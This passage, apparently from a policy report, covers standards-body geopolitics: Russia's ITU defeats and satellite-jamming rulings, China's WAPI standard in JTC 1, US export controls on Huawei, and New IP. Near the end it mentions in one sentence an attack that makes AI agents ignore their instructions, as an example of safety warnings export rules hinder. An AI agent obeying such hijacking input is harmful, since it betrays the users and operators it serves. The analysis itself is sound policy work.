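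Both views could be right. The diplomats described a reluctance to oppose Russia openly, and ITU elections use secret ballots. A government that wants Russian trade can vote against Russia in Doha without Russia finding out. But at a standardisation assembly, somebody has to object to a Russian candidate in front of the other delegations. If fatigue is growing, it may therefore show first in 2028, when the current study-group terms end and Russia can nominate people again.

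The practical effect on Russia is moderate. The Council oversees the ITU's budget, strategy and administration between conferences. A state without a seat can send an observer, who cannot vote. Russia's next chance to win a seat on either body is in 2030.

Alexander points out that the United States and China each won seats on both the Council and the Board, so having a powerful rival did not rule a country out. China kept its place despite years of disputes with the United States over technology, but Russia was voted out within months of launching a full-scale invasion.

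### Complaints about jammed satellites

The Board election mattered partly because the Board had spent two years dealing with complaints about Russia. A television satellite receives a programme from a ground station and relays it to viewers. Someone who sends the satellite a stronger signal on the same frequency can drown out or replace the programme. Signals from navigation satellites such as GPS are very faint when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can jam a receiver with noise, or "spoof" it with false signals so that it calculates the wrong position.

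States first try to settle such cases between themselves, and can then take them to the Board. Governments elect the Board's members, but the ITU's Constitution requires those members to serve as "custodians of an international public trust" and to stay out of decisions that directly concern their own country.

In June 2024 the Board considered complaints from France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Sweden and Ukraine about repeated interference with their television satellites, mostly on channels that carried Ukrainian programmes. Some of the interfering signals drowned out the broadcast and others replaced it. The complaints included interruptions to children's channels, according to RFE/RL's *UN Body Condemns Russian Satellite Interference In Europe*.

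Two satellite operators had separately traced the signals to the areas of Moscow, Kaliningrad and Pavlovka. Russia said that its own monitoring had detected nothing that could cause the problem. ITU's *Summary of Decisions of the 96th Meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2024) records that the Board condemned deliberate interference "in the strictest terms". The Board asked Russia to stop any such action at once and to report on its investigation before the next meeting.

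By March 2025 Russia had still not supplied the information. It said it had investigated and found no interference at the time. Support for the complaining states had meanwhile grown, with eight countries signing a joint complaint and 17 other EU members and the United Kingdom backing it, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *EU states and Ukraine report Russia's interference with satellites to the UN* (2025). A monitoring station at Leeheim in Germany had also located the sources in Russia and Crimea, and the Board concluded that nobody disputed these locations (ITU's *Summary of Decisions of the 98th Meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2025) lists Crimea separately from Russian territory).

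The Board could establish these facts without Russia's help because anyone with the right equipment can locate a radio transmitter from abroad. A body that tried to judge whether a government had misused an AI system would rarely have such evidence, because a model running inside a military network gives off no signal that neighbouring countries can measure.

Russia then changed its argument. In July 2025 its digital ministry told the Board that European states had forfeited the right to protest about jamming because they used the same satellites for civilian purposes and to support Ukraine's armed forces. Russia also promised to try to avoid affecting non-military uses. De Selding reported both statements in *Russia to international regulators*.

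The Board rejected that reasoning at the same July meeting, when it considered a complaint from Estonia, Finland, Latvia and Lithuania about navigation signals. It found that Russia was deliberately jamming receivers in the region to protect its own infrastructure, presumably against drones that navigate by satellite. It said that a war between two countries did not release them from their obligations to others or justify endangering lives in states that were not fighting. ITU's *Harmful Interference to Radio Navigation Satellite Service* sets out this decision and later ones.

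In November 2025 the Board recorded that the interference with French and Swedish satellites came from Russian military installations, whose details Russia could not share. The ITU's Constitution leaves states free to run their military radio installations as they wish, but also requires those installations to avoid harmful interference as far as possible. The Board decided that this requirement gave it a mandate to consider the case, and again urged Russia to stop the interference.

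Within 17 months Russia went from saying that it could detect no interference, to defending jamming as legitimate, to discussing how its military could reduce the effects. That is some progress, and the Board's repeated findings probably helped, although European governments were also pressing Russia directly.

The Board's membership makes it hard to believe that it was only a Western instrument. Only three of its 12 members came from NATO countries (Canada, France and Italy), and the others included specialists from China, India, Kazakhstan and Saudi Arabia. The published decisions on Russia record no dissent. The Board also ruled against the United States and Norway, and in June 2024 it strongly urged them to switch off Starlink satellite terminals operating in Iran without permission.

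### Whether the rulings changed anything

The results were poor. In November 2025 interference was still disrupting Swedish satellites, while France and Luxembourg were checking whether theirs remained affected. The navigation problem had grown worse by March 2026, when the three Baltic states reported interference at lower altitudes as well as high ones, and more disruption to mobile phone networks. Latvia said that Russia had not answered its reports. The Board "strongly urged" Russia to solve the problem immediately, in much the same language as before.

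The Board cannot fine a state or take away its frequencies for jamming. It can publicize jamming, but was cautious about doing so. In June 2024, France, the Netherlands and Sweden asked the ITU to publish information about the television case, as a resolution from the Bucharest conference allows. The Board called this premature, then and again in March 2025. In July it had ITU staff draft a web page, but in November it put publication on hold because Russia was talking to the states concerned. It did let the staff publish a page about interference with navigation.

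A similar complaint against Israel ended better. Jordan and Egypt had reported interference with navigation signals, and Israel could not at first identify a matching source on its territory. After ITU staff arranged meetings in July 2025, Israel committed to transmitting only when there was an imminent and verifiable threat to life or critical infrastructure, for no more than 15 minutes at a time. The Board had received no further complaints by November.

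Israel was also fighting a war, so war alone does not prevent a state from complying. But Israel has peace treaties with Jordan and Egypt and had reasons to keep both countries satisfied. Russia regards most of the states complaining about it as supporters of its enemy, and satisfying them would mean giving up a defence against drones.

States also ignore the Board in peacetime. It has repeatedly told Italy to stop interfering with its neighbours' FM radio stations, and in November 2025 it complained of an "almost total absence of progress". In the Starlink case, it had also seen no progress from the United States and Norway by March 2025. A ruling against Russia was therefore hindered both by the war and by a general lack of enforcement that existed before it.

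Some governments want a firmer response to satellite interference, and Lithuania led a proposal for one at Doha, according to EconoTimes' *Russia Seeks ITU Posts With Influence Over AI and Satellite Complaints* (2026).

Russia still deals with the Board. It has argued its case in writing and met French, Swedish and Lithuanian officials. An ITU agenda for November 2025 lists a Russian complaint about interference with Russia's satellites. If Varlamov had won a seat, he would have had to stay out of cases about Russia, but he could have helped write the rules that the Board applies to everyone.

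## The dispute over China's WAPI wireless security standard in JTC 1

The measures against Russia were a response to a war, but the United States and China have clashed openly over a standard, China's WAPI standard for wireless network security. The dispute took place in JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee that later created the AI subcommittee. China lost the decisive vote in 2006 and its delegates walked out of two meetings, but it was still voting on wireless standards in JTC 1 in the early 2020s.

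### A secret cipher for Chinese wireless networks

The IEEE, a US-based engineering association, writes the 802.11 standards that Wi-Fi equipment follows. Early Wi-Fi used a weak form of encryption called WEP. Its keys were short, at 40 bits, and everyone on a network shared the same one (Gao 2008, *WAPI*). In August 2001 China's Ministry of Information Industry set up a group of research institutes and companies, including Huawei and Lenovo, to design something better. The group developed WAPI (WLAN Authentication and Privacy Infrastructure), which China's standards body, SAC, published as a national standard in May 2003.

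Under WAPI, a laptop and the access point it is joining each present a digital certificate, and a separate server checks both, so the laptop can detect a fake access point. The two devices then agree on a key and encrypt their traffic with a block cipher, which scrambles data in fixed-size chunks. The Chinese government treated the cipher as a state secret and allowed only eleven companies, all Chinese, to use it.

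The IEEE was fixing the same weaknesses with an amendment called 802.11i, which encrypted data with AES, a published block cipher. WAPI encrypted data with a block cipher that outsiders could not examine, and it used elliptic-curve cryptography to check identities. Gao considers WAPI the more advanced design because it used elliptic-curve cryptography, but that method did a different job from AES.

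On 26 November 2003 the Chinese government announced that from 1 December it would ban the production, import and sale of wireless equipment that did not comply with WAPI. It then gave foreign companies until 1 June 2004 to comply. To sell in China, they would have had to reach a manufacturing agreement with one of eleven Chinese firms, many of which were their competitors.

China said it was acting for security, and WEP did have real flaws, but China also had a commercial motive. Most Chinese electronics makers depended on foreign technology and earned margins as low as 2 or 3 per cent, and the government hoped that home-grown standards would change this.

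Intel said it had no plans to sell chips that supported WAPI. In March 2004 three members of the US administration, including Secretary of State Colin Powell, wrote to two Chinese vice-premiers to object. At trade talks on 21 April, China agreed to suspend the requirement indefinitely, revise WAPI in response to comments, and take part in international standards bodies' work on wireless encryption. According to Gao, the United States promised in return to ease some controls on high-tech exports and to support China's bid for "market economy status" at the World Trade Organization.

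China was in a weak position. Only one company, Founder, had certified WAPI products by April, and two Chinese officials told Gao that its access points were too expensive to produce and did not work with existing Wi-Fi. Chinese companies also opposed the policy, and the National Bureau of Asian Research's *China's Technology Standards Policy Workshop Report* (2006) suggests that WAPI might have survived as a national standard without their opposition.

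Trade negotiators had settled the most damaging part of the dispute, the import ban, almost two years before JTC 1 voted. The vote still mattered because WTO rules favour international standards. If JTC 1 had approved WAPI, China could have brought back its requirement on much firmer legal ground.

### Visas, an agenda and a walkout

China proposed WAPI to ISO and the IEC in July 2004. The United Kingdom submitted the rival 802.11i, according to Carlo (2004). The two proposals first came before SC 6, the JTC 1 subcommittee on telecommunications, together that November at a meeting in Orlando, Florida.

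The United States refused visas to three of the five Chinese representatives, all wireless experts, so they could not defend their proposal. SAC accused the US government of conspiring with the IEEE. Gao reports no evidence that officials refused the visas because of WAPI, but the refusals still put China at a disadvantage.

SC 6 agreed to hold a special meeting in another country. But when delegates met near Frankfurt in February 2005, the organisers took WAPI off the agenda, citing procedural rules. Network Computing's *China Walks Out Of Wireless LAN Security Talks* (2005) adds that ISO had moved the proposal onto a slower track. The Chinese delegation walked out and went home.

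WAPI was back under consideration within three months, when ISO agreed at a May meeting to evaluate it alongside 802.11i. In August, experts from both sides met in Beijing to try to combine the two. The IEEE had offered since 2003 to work WAPI into its own amendment. The talks failed, and the Chinese group later complained that the IEEE had been condescending.

Visas are a weak point in any system that depends on experts meeting in person. By delaying or refusing them, a host government can change who attends without casting a vote or breaking an ISO rule, even unintentionally. Committees can reduce the problem by meeting in third countries or online, and members can vote by correspondence without travelling. But a delegation that misses the meeting loses its chance to answer objections before other members make up their minds. This would matter for AI too, because American consular guidance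 for Chinese applicants has warned that experts in sensitive technical fields may face up to 30 extra days of checks.

### The 2006 ballots

In October 2005 both proposals went to a "fast-track" ballot, in which JTC 1's members vote on an existing standard without first working through committee drafts. The approval thresholds, printed on the cover of the WAPI draft (ISO/IEC, 2005), were much the same as in an ordinary enquiry ballot and included support from 75 per cent of all votes cast. Voting ran until 7 March 2006.

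The fast track suited 802.11i, which the IEEE had already finished, better than it suited WAPI. IEEE 802 (2005), the IEEE's committee for local networks, argued that the Chinese text needed several rounds of revision and deliberately left out the block cipher, without which nobody could build a compatible product. The advice was self-interested, but the point about the cipher was hard to answer. China published the cipher in January 2006, in Chinese, two months before the ballot closed. According to an email from O'Hara, an engineer at Cisco, the Chinese delegation had itself intended to press for a fast-track vote, so unfair treatment does not explain the choice of procedure.

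Gao counts 8 of 30 votes (27 per cent) for WAPI and 24 of 31 (77 per cent) for 802.11i. InformationWeek put the shares at 22 and 86 per cent, so the two probably counted different sets of votes. WAPI lost heavily on either count, but the IEEE's victory may have been narrower than it looked, because on Gao's figures 802.11i would have fallen below 75 per cent if one supporter had voted against it.

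Some national bodies objected in their comments that China had developed WAPI behind closed doors, that it had not disclosed all the algorithms, and that the design seemed incompatible with existing Wi-Fi. An undisclosed cipher could contain a back door. New Zealand's standards body nevertheless thought parts of WAPI could be valuable additions to later standards.

Some members also complained of intense lobbying, and documents from the time support their complaints. *Proposed general comments for NB's on ISO/IEC JTC1 Fast Track ballot* (2006), from the IEEE's Wi-Fi working group, IEEE 802.11, lists objections that a national body could attach to a vote against WAPI. The group's minutes (IEEE 802.11, 2006) show that it reviewed and approved the list on 17 January, midway through the ballot.

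The fast-track rules printed on the draft did not forbid this. Many national bodies probably lacked their own specialists in wireless cryptography and welcomed the help. But some of the technical reasons for rejecting WAPI may therefore have come from its competitor.

SAC appealed in April and May 2006, accusing the IEEE of conspiracy, insults and threats. InformationWeek's *China Group Claims 'Conspiracy' Behind WLAN Security-Standard Defeat* reported that the Chinese industry group claimed to have 49 pieces of evidence that the IEEE had misled ISO and its members. In June, members met in Prague to address the ballot comments. LinuxSecurity's *china walks out of encryption meeting* reported that the Chinese delegation walked out again, saying in a statement that continuing was "meaningless" in such an unfair atmosphere.

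The others continued without it and confirmed the result, and 802.11i became an ISO/IEC standard in July (Ellinger, 2006). ISO and the IEC dismissed China's appeals, and the WAPI project was deleted from the work programme on 16 April 2007 (Genorma, *ISO/IEC 8802-11:2005/DAmd 7*).

### A second attempt, which China abandoned

By 2008 China was trying again, this time for a separate standard alongside 802.11i as an alternative. In *The Validity of WAPI IS Option* (2008), the China National Body told SC 6 that it would not adopt 802.11i as a Chinese standard because of "security loopholes and structural weaknesses". It noted that WAPI had been used at the Beijing Olympics and warned that new obstacles would "hurt again the feeling of China".

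China submitted a formal proposal in October 2009. The IEEE's group on JTC 1 expected it to pass and began a technical review. *Minutes of JTC1 ad hoc in Los Angeles in January 2010* (Yee, 2010) summarises the review by Dan Harkins, who found that an attacker might be able to sit between two devices and intercept the exchange of keys, and that guessing a password offline would be faster than with 802.11. Harkins belonged to the rival camp, but his claims were specific enough for other cryptographers to check.

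The same minutes show that China had improved its draft. It now offered AES alongside the Chinese cipher and used a widely accepted format for certificates, which answered two of the main criticisms of the first version. (Yee's listed employer was the US National Security Agency, so the Chinese were not the only side with a government interest in the outcome.)

The project passed its first ballot, and in 2011 the two sides discussed the comments by teleconference. Myles (2011), in *Minutes of JTC1 ad hoc in Atlanta in Nov 11*, records that a compromise was taking shape in which the IEEE group would accept the proposal if it dropped its claims that 802.11 was insecure. But China withdrew the project late that year, for reasons that remain unclear.

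### WAPI at home

China could use WAPI without JTC 1's approval. In December 2005, while the first ballot was still open, three ministries told government buyers to prioritise domestic wireless technology. China regarded this as lawful because it had made no WTO commitments on government procurement. The day after the ballot closed, the information ministry backed a new industry alliance of 22 organisations to promote WAPI. From 2009, regulators required mobile phones with Wi-Fi to support WAPI.

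Few people seem to have used WAPI. Laptops and phones had to work with Wi-Fi networks worldwide, so manufacturers could add WAPI but could not drop 802.11. After losing the vote, China could fall back on a national standard with little legal difficulty, but this made it a poor option commercially.

A country would probably find it easier to leave the committee over AI safety than over wireless security. If China and the United States tested their AI models by different methods, the models would work just as well, and users might never notice. Only companies that wanted to sell in markets demanding both sets of tests would pay for both. A country that lost a vote on AI testing would therefore have less commercial reason to return to the committee.

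### Did the procedure work?

There is a fairly strong case that the process worked, if its aim was to choose a standard and keep the losing side participating. Both proposals faced the same ballot and the same threshold. Neither walkout stopped the work, and China returned each time. China's second draft was better than its first, and in 2011 even the IEEE was prepared to let a version of WAPI proceed.

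China's growing influence is weaker evidence. *Standards, Stakeholders, and Innovation* (Kennedy and Suttmeier, 2008) describes China's increasing involvement in international standards organisations. But China's economy and technology companies were growing rapidly, so it would probably have gained influence whatever JTC 1 did about WAPI. It also gained little say over Wi-Fi security.

China never accepted that the result was fair or that 802.11i was secure. According to IEEE 802 (2017), China raised security concerns in many later ballots on IEEE standards, and the IEEE usually replied that it knew of no specific defects and invited China to describe an attack in detail. In May 2017 China accused the IEEE of violating the JTC 1 Directives, which IEEE 802 denied. In *Closing report of the IEEE 802 JTC1 SC is not dull*, Andrew Myles, who chaired the IEEE's committee on JTC 1, described a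 Chinese vote against a 2021 Wi-Fi amendment as "their usual complaint". The amendment passed anyway. Stanley (2022) was still sending SC 6 answers to Chinese comments on a Wi-Fi standard in August 2022.

The winners were not entirely comfortable with the procedure either. In 2011 the IEEE group discussed asking SC 6 to promise not to modify or extend IEEE standards without the IEEE's agreement. Myles acknowledged in his minutes that such a rule would have affected WAPI. It would have protected the IEEE's work from clumsy changes but made it harder for another challenger to get a hearing.

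The ballot determined which text became the international standard, but it could not resolve the disagreement about security, because counting national votes does not show whether a cipher is safe. JTC 1 had no independent laboratory to examine both designs, so its members had to weigh claims from two interested parties, one of which had kept its cipher secret until late in the vote.

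## US export controls and Huawei's place in standards meetings

China and the IEEE fought over WAPI mainly through the committee's own ballots and appeals. In May 2019 the United States disrupted standards work from outside the committees. The Commerce Department put Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, on its Entity List, so nobody could give Huawei American technology without a licence. American engineers now had reason to worry that explaining an idea to a Huawei colleague in a meeting would break the law, even though no standards body had expelled Huawei or voted on its place.

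### Why a conversation can be an export

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can add an organisation to its Entity List if it has reasonable cause to believe that the organisation has acted against American national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. The bureau added Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates on 16 May 2019, and another 46 affiliates that August.

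Anyone sending Huawei an item covered by the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) then needed a licence, which the bureau would normally refuse. The regulations place most ordinary American products and know-how in a residual category called EAR99, which companies can usually export to China without a licence. Huawei's listing imposed the licence requirement on these too.

The regulations also treat technical information as an item. In *Authorization of Certain "Items" to Entities on the Entity List* (2022), the bureau noted that technology may take "any tangible or intangible form, such as written or oral communication". An American who explains a production method to a Huawei engineer has exported it, even if they are in the same room. IEEE warned its volunteers that an email or a conversation could count as a transfer, and that violations could lead to fines or prison. Non-American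 volunteers living outside the United States also had to comply, because IEEE is a New York corporation.

Published information is exempt from the export controls, and the regulations treat a talk at a meeting open to the interested public as publication. A committee's legal position therefore depended on how open its meetings were. The Treasury's guidance on Iranian experts did not resolve this question, because the Treasury administers a separate set of sanctions.

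### IEEE limits Huawei's reviewers for eleven days

Within a week of the listing, the IEEE Standards Association issued ground rules for its meetings. Huawei's engineers could still attend public sessions, propose technology, comment on drafts and vote. The association's reasons were that it intended to publish its drafts and that anyone who paid the fee could attend. It left participants to consult their own lawyers about private conversations.

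IEEE was stricter about its journals, where reviewers read papers that are not yet public. In its statement of 22 May, it barred listed organisations and their employees from seeing a manuscript until IEEE had accepted it. They could therefore review a paper only when it was too late to influence that decision.

Chinese researchers were angry, and the China Computer Federation said it would suspend cooperation with IEEE's publications division, according to SiliconIndia's *Science publisher IEEE lifts ban on Huawei reviewers*. On 2 June IEEE let Huawei employees review and edit papers again. South China Morning Post's *US-based engineering body IEEE reinstates Huawei employees to peer review process* reports that the US government had told IEEE that export controls did not apply to its publishing.

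IEEE had therefore restricted Huawei's reviewers more than the US government required. This was understandable because being too lenient could lead to prosecution, even though being too strict would offend Chinese members. A smaller organisation might have waited much longer for an answer from the government.

IEEE (2019) also published answers to common questions, including what makes a meeting "open". The organisers must intend that all interested and technically qualified people can attend, any fee must roughly reflect the cost of the meeting, and attendees must be free to take notes. IEEE's own standards meetings met these conditions fairly easily, but ISO and IEC working groups, which only appointed experts can join, would have found it harder.

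### American companies hold back

The Commerce Department tried to protect some standards work. In May 2019 it issued a temporary licence that let companies deal with Huawei as necessary to develop standards for 5G mobile networks. In August the department removed this permission, on the grounds that the existing rules already allowed enough. At the same time it posted a *General Advisory Opinion Concerning Prohibited Activities*, which listed much of what those rules forbade.

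Without a licence, an American could not take part in a non-public committee or working group with a listed firm if anyone there disclosed controlled technology that was not already public. The same applied to emails, prototypes, flowcharts and documents on a closed website. Position papers were safer if the author intended the technology in them to become public, for example in the final standard. This was little help to an engineer on an ISO committee, where most of the work happens in closed meetings and on closed document servers.

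In response, some American firms "stopped sharing information and data in international standards bodies", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) in *Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations*. Standards bodies also began to see the United States as a poor place to hold meetings. Part of the difficulty was that participants often did not have to declare who employed them, so a company could not easily check whether a listed firm was present. One organisation expected its lawyers to forbid it to attend any meeting that a listed firm might join.

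It is hard to say how large this retreat was because the bureau gives no count of withdrawn proposals or missed meetings, and its account draws on comments from companies and standards organisations that wanted looser rules. *Commerce Eases Export Controls on Standards-Setting Activities*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also describes American firms holding back for fear of accidentally breaking the rules. The general picture is more credible, though, because the bureau was admitting that its own policy had backfired.

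Huawei stayed in many of the same organisations and kept making proposals, including one at the ITU for New IP, a redesign of the internet's protocols. The US export controls on Huawei seem to have reduced American participation in standards work more than Chinese participation.

### Three repairs

The bureau changed its regulations three times to bring American companies back. The first change, *Release of "Technology" to Certain Entities on the Entity List* (June 2020), let them share some technology with Huawei in standards organisations and withdrew the bureau's advisory opinion. The bureau extended this permission in September 2022 and July 2024.

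| | June 2020 | September 2022 | July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | Huawei and its 114 listed affiliates | All firms listed under the Entity List's main provision | All end users restricted under the same part of the regulations, including military end users |
| Technology | Low-level technology | Low-level technology and software, and some encryption | Same as 2022 |
| Activity | Writing or revising a standard in a recognised consensus body | Developing, adopting or applying a voluntary standard in any body, if the standard will be published | Also covers mandatory standards and work on standards already published |
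| Still needs a licence | Releases to other listed firms; all software and encryption | Releases to firms restricted under other provisions; work on unpublished standards; talks unrelated to standards | More sensitive technology; work on unpublished standards; talks unrelated to standards |

"Low-level" technology means anything in the EAR99 category, plus technology that the United States controls only for anti-terrorism reasons. Companies can usually send both kinds to an unlisted Chinese firm without a licence.

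The 2020 rule only partly solved the problem. It let Americans talk to Huawei but not to other listed companies in the same meeting, and it applied only in organisations that met a demanding federal definition of a "voluntary consensus standards body". Gesmer Updegrove, a law firm that represents standards organisations, offered them a memo on how to qualify so they could "safely admit Huawei to full participation". Most of the 22 organisations and individuals that commented on the rule told the bureau that American companies remained uncertain.

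In 2022 the bureau began basing its rule on whether the activity was standards work, rather than on what kind of organisation was holding the meeting. It also added certain encryption technology to what could be shared, which is more sensitive than technology classified as EAR99 but necessary for many standards on secure communication.

The bureau announced that this version applied to every firm on the Entity List, but the exemption lifted only the licence requirement under the list's main provision. The bureau acknowledged in 2024 that it had added more than 400 organisations since June 2020 with licence requirements under other provisions. A company that wanted to rely on the exemption had to find out which provision applied to each listed firm in the meeting.

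The 2024 rule puts low-level technology outside the regulations when someone releases it for standards work, no matter who receives it, rather than waiving a licence for particular firms. It also covers testing products against a standard after the standard is published, which is when commenters had said most such testing happens.

This probably helps standards work involving Russia too. One commenter had complained that the restrictions on Russia and Belarus harmed standards work more than the Entity List did, because they covered even some EAR99 technology. Technology that isn't subject to the regulations shouldn't be subject to those restrictions either, though the bureau mentioned only end users restricted under the Entity List's part of the regulations. It gave the example of the International Civil Aviation Organization, where American and Russian aviation agencies both help set safety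 standards.

Both Republican and Democratic administrations contributed to these repairs, which suggests that the policy does not depend on one party. The official reason was competition with other countries. The bureau argued in 2022 and 2024 that losing American leadership in standards threatened national security more than releasing low-level technology did. The exemption therefore seems fairly safe while officials believe that American companies benefit from attending, but would be less safe if they came to see a committee as mainly helping China.

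The bureau can also act quickly, because export rules are exempt from the usual requirements for advance notice and public comment. All three changes took effect on the day of publication, and a repeal could too. The exemption was still in place in January 2026, according to CustomsMobile's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*.

### One test method, two conversations

Suppose an American engineer has developed a method for measuring how often an image classifier fails when someone slightly alters a picture. A committee is writing a standard on the subject, which it plans to publish. The method is classified as EAR99, and an engineer from a Chinese firm on the US Entity List wants to understand it.

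First she explains the method in a committee session that anyone interested may attend, and people take notes. This makes the method public, so the export regulations do not apply to it. This was true even in May 2019, before any of the fixes to the rules. It would also be true of more sensitive technology, as long as it was unclassified and she had the right to make it public.

Afterwards the Chinese engineer asks her to go through one step again in a private room. Under the 2019 advisory opinion, this would have been a non-public technical discussion, and she would probably have needed a licence. From June 2020 she could have explained the step if he worked for Huawei and the committee belonged to a recognised consensus body, but not if he worked for another listed firm. Today she may explain it whoever employs him, because the method is low-level, the discussion serves the standard, and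 the committee intends to publish the result.

Then he asks how her company fixed the failures that the method revealed in its own product. She starts to describe an unpublished training technique that the committee does not need for its standard. The change of subject alone means that she now needs a licence, which the government would probably refuse.

If the test method relied on more sensitive technology, such as the design of an advanced AI chip, the exemption would not cover any of the private discussion, even if all of it concerned the standard.

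A careful company might tell its engineers to avoid private meetings with firms on the US Entity List. That would make compromises harder to reach, because delegates often find them more easily in private than in front of a full committee.

### Chinese AI organisations and the measures of 2026

The same rules now apply to Chinese AI developers. The bureau listed Zhipu, which develops large language models, in January 2025, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, that March.

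Since July 2024, the standards exemption has applied regardless of who receives the technology, and new additions to the Entity List do not override it. For example, Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes a licence requirement "for all items subject to the EAR". Low-level technology that an American releases for standards work is not subject to the EAR, so it needs no licence. An American can therefore lawfully discuss a draft AI standard with a Zhipu engineer.

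The American measures of 2026 have mostly concerned hardware. In November the department tightened its rules on selling AI chips to data centres abroad, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Later that month the bureau listed Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, and six other firms in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand because of the risk that they would divert advanced chips. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) reports that one of the seven is a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba. Alibaba itself, which develops the Qwen models, was not listed. Neither measure targets what people may say in a standards meeting.

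In 2025 a US interagency committee approved adding more than 100 further Chinese companies, including the AI developer DeepSeek, to the export blacklist. The administration had not listed them by June 2026 because it wanted to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). Listing DeepSeek would not remove it from standards committees or stop Americans from writing standards with it, but they could no longer privately share even low-level unpublished technology with the company for any other purpose, as they usually can now.

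A September 2025 rule would have extended such restrictions to affiliates of listed firms. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended it until 9 November 2026 as tensions with China eased. If the rule were in force, it would not change the standards exemption, but engineers would have to be careful with many more people when discussing anything other than the standard.

American companies may still be more cautious than the law requires, as some were after 2019. They have less reason for caution now, because the exemption no longer depends on identifying every participant in a meeting.

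### What safety work the exemption leaves out

The exemption, like the Treasury's guidance on sanctioned countries, works best for information meant to become public, so it leaves out some of the most useful AI safety information.

Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are the clearest case. Anyone who has them can run the model and remove its safeguards. In January 2025 the bureau issued a rule on access to advanced chips and the most advanced American models. The rule added the weights of the most capable closed models to the control list (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg). Those weights are not low-level technology, so the standards exemption does not cover them. The government has since stopped enforcing the rule but had not rescinded it by mid-2026, according to Miller & Chevalier.

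Without that rule, a lawyer could perhaps argue that model weights are ordinary EAR99 technology and that a committee needs them to develop a test, but few American companies would want to try this argument. American companies would also refuse, for commercial reasons, to give a Chinese rival their best model, so export law is probably not the main obstacle.

The exemption matters more for evaluations, the tests developers run to find out whether a model can do something dangerous. It requires the committee to intend to publish its standard, but not to publish every working document. An American developer could therefore show a listed Chinese firm unpublished test results to help a committee choose a method, if those results contained only low-level technology.

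Tests for the worst dangers are harder to share. A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may contain technical details that the United States controls for that reason, and the exemption does not cover them. Developers also want to keep many test questions secret, because a model trained on the answers will appear more capable than it is. If an American developer and a listed Chinese one agreed on a confidential set of tests, with no plan to publish a standard, they could not use the exemption.

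The rules are least helpful when one company wants to warn another. Suppose an American developer discovers an attack that makes many companies' AI agents ignore their instructions, and a listed Chinese firm's agents are also vulnerable. The developer could help write a standard for reporting such attacks, but it would probably need a licence to give the Chinese firm unpublished technical details of this one. It could avoid needing a licence by publishing the details, but then criminals could use the attack before companies had fixed their agents.

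Standards organisations raised the same problem with the bureau after the 2022 rule. One said that restrictions on sharing information kept it from receiving urgent news about cyber incidents and vulnerabilities. Another warned that large listed firms might not disclose the flaws they found if other members excluded them. American export controls do not stop a Chinese firm from telling an American one about a flaw, but a company may be less willing to share such information if it cannot get any in return.

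Some commenters asked the bureau to exempt discussion of emerging issues among members of standards organisations, even when the discussion was not part of developing a standard. The 2024 rule widened the permitted activities, but they must still concern developing, adopting or applying a standard. A general exchange of safety warnings with a listed firm therefore remains outside the exemption unless the information is public.

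The government could loosen this restriction selectively by licensing a particular exchange or by adding specific kinds of AI safety information to the exemption, as it did for encryption in 2022. The bureau asked then whether the exemption was broad enough for standards in AI and other fields, but in 2024 it left the list of permitted technologies unchanged.

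## What the ITU should standardise: from Huawei's New IP to the 2026 AI resolution

US export controls affected who could talk to Huawei, but the company still proposed new work at the ITU. Its most ambitious proposal, New IP, would have had the ITU redesign the protocol that carries all internet traffic. Much of the dispute was about whether the ITU should do this work at all, and governments have since had a similar argument about artificial intelligence.

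### Huawei proposes a new internet protocol

Computers split data into packets before sending it over the internet. The Internet Protocol (IP) sets the format of the address on each packet, which routers read to pass the packet on. IP does not guarantee when a packet will arrive, or that it will arrive at all. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) develops the protocol. It is a group of engineers that anyone can join, and it has no member governments.

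In September 2019 Huawei, the state-owned operators China Mobile and China Unicom, and China's industry ministry asked the ITU to begin long-term research on a new design. They submitted the proposal to the advisory group that sets priorities for the ITU-T study groups.

The case for New IP started from weaknesses that most network engineers would recognise. A surgeon operating a robot in another city needs every command to arrive within milliseconds, which ordinary IP cannot guarantee. IP addresses also have a fixed length, which is wasteful for a tiny sensor that sends a few bytes a day. New IP would have allowed addresses of different lengths, so that sensors, satellites and factory machines could share a network more easily. Senders can also forge the address on a packet, which makes it hard to trace an attack that floods a website with traffic. Huawei wanted the network itself to check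 who was sending.

The IETF replied in March 2020 that engineers could extend the existing protocols to meet such needs. It already had a working group on guaranteed delivery times. If a second organisation designed a replacement, it would duplicate this work and might split the internet into networks that could not easily communicate.

Other critics worried about state control. In the Financial Times article *Inside China's controversial mission to reinvent the internet*, Murgia and Gross (2020) reported that the design included a "shut up command" that could let a central point in the network cut off a particular address. Russia supported the proposal, but Britain, Sweden and the United States feared that it would give state-run internet providers detailed control over what citizens did online.

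Huawei answered that New IP was purely technical research, was open to engineers from any country, and involved no mechanism of control. The ability to cut off an address also has legitimate uses, such as stopping a flood of traffic from a hijacked machine.

The duplication argument was the stronger of the two, because anyone could check what the IETF was working on, although the IETF was also defending its own territory, as the IEEE had done against WAPI. The argument about control was more speculative. China already censors the internet thoroughly using the existing protocol, so it hardly needed New IP for that, but a network that verified every sender would have made censorship easier for governments with less expertise.

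New IP never became an ITU project. Study groups normally take on work by agreement, so opponents could block it by continuing to object. The groups discussed related proposals during 2020 but did not agree to start the work. China later promoted some of the same ideas to developing countries under the name IPv6+.

The ITU has moved further from internet architecture since then. At the 2022 Plenipotentiary Conference, US negotiators managed to "hold the line" against more ambitious changes to a resolution on IP-based networks, according to USCIB, an American business association. Two years later, the ITU's standardisation assembly in New Delhi recognised the regional registries, the non-governmental bodies that hand out IP addresses, as "key players". The Internet Society, a non-profit organisation that supports the IETF, says in *ITU World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly 2024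 (WTSA-24)* (2024) that the assembly completed ITU-T's shift away from address allocation.

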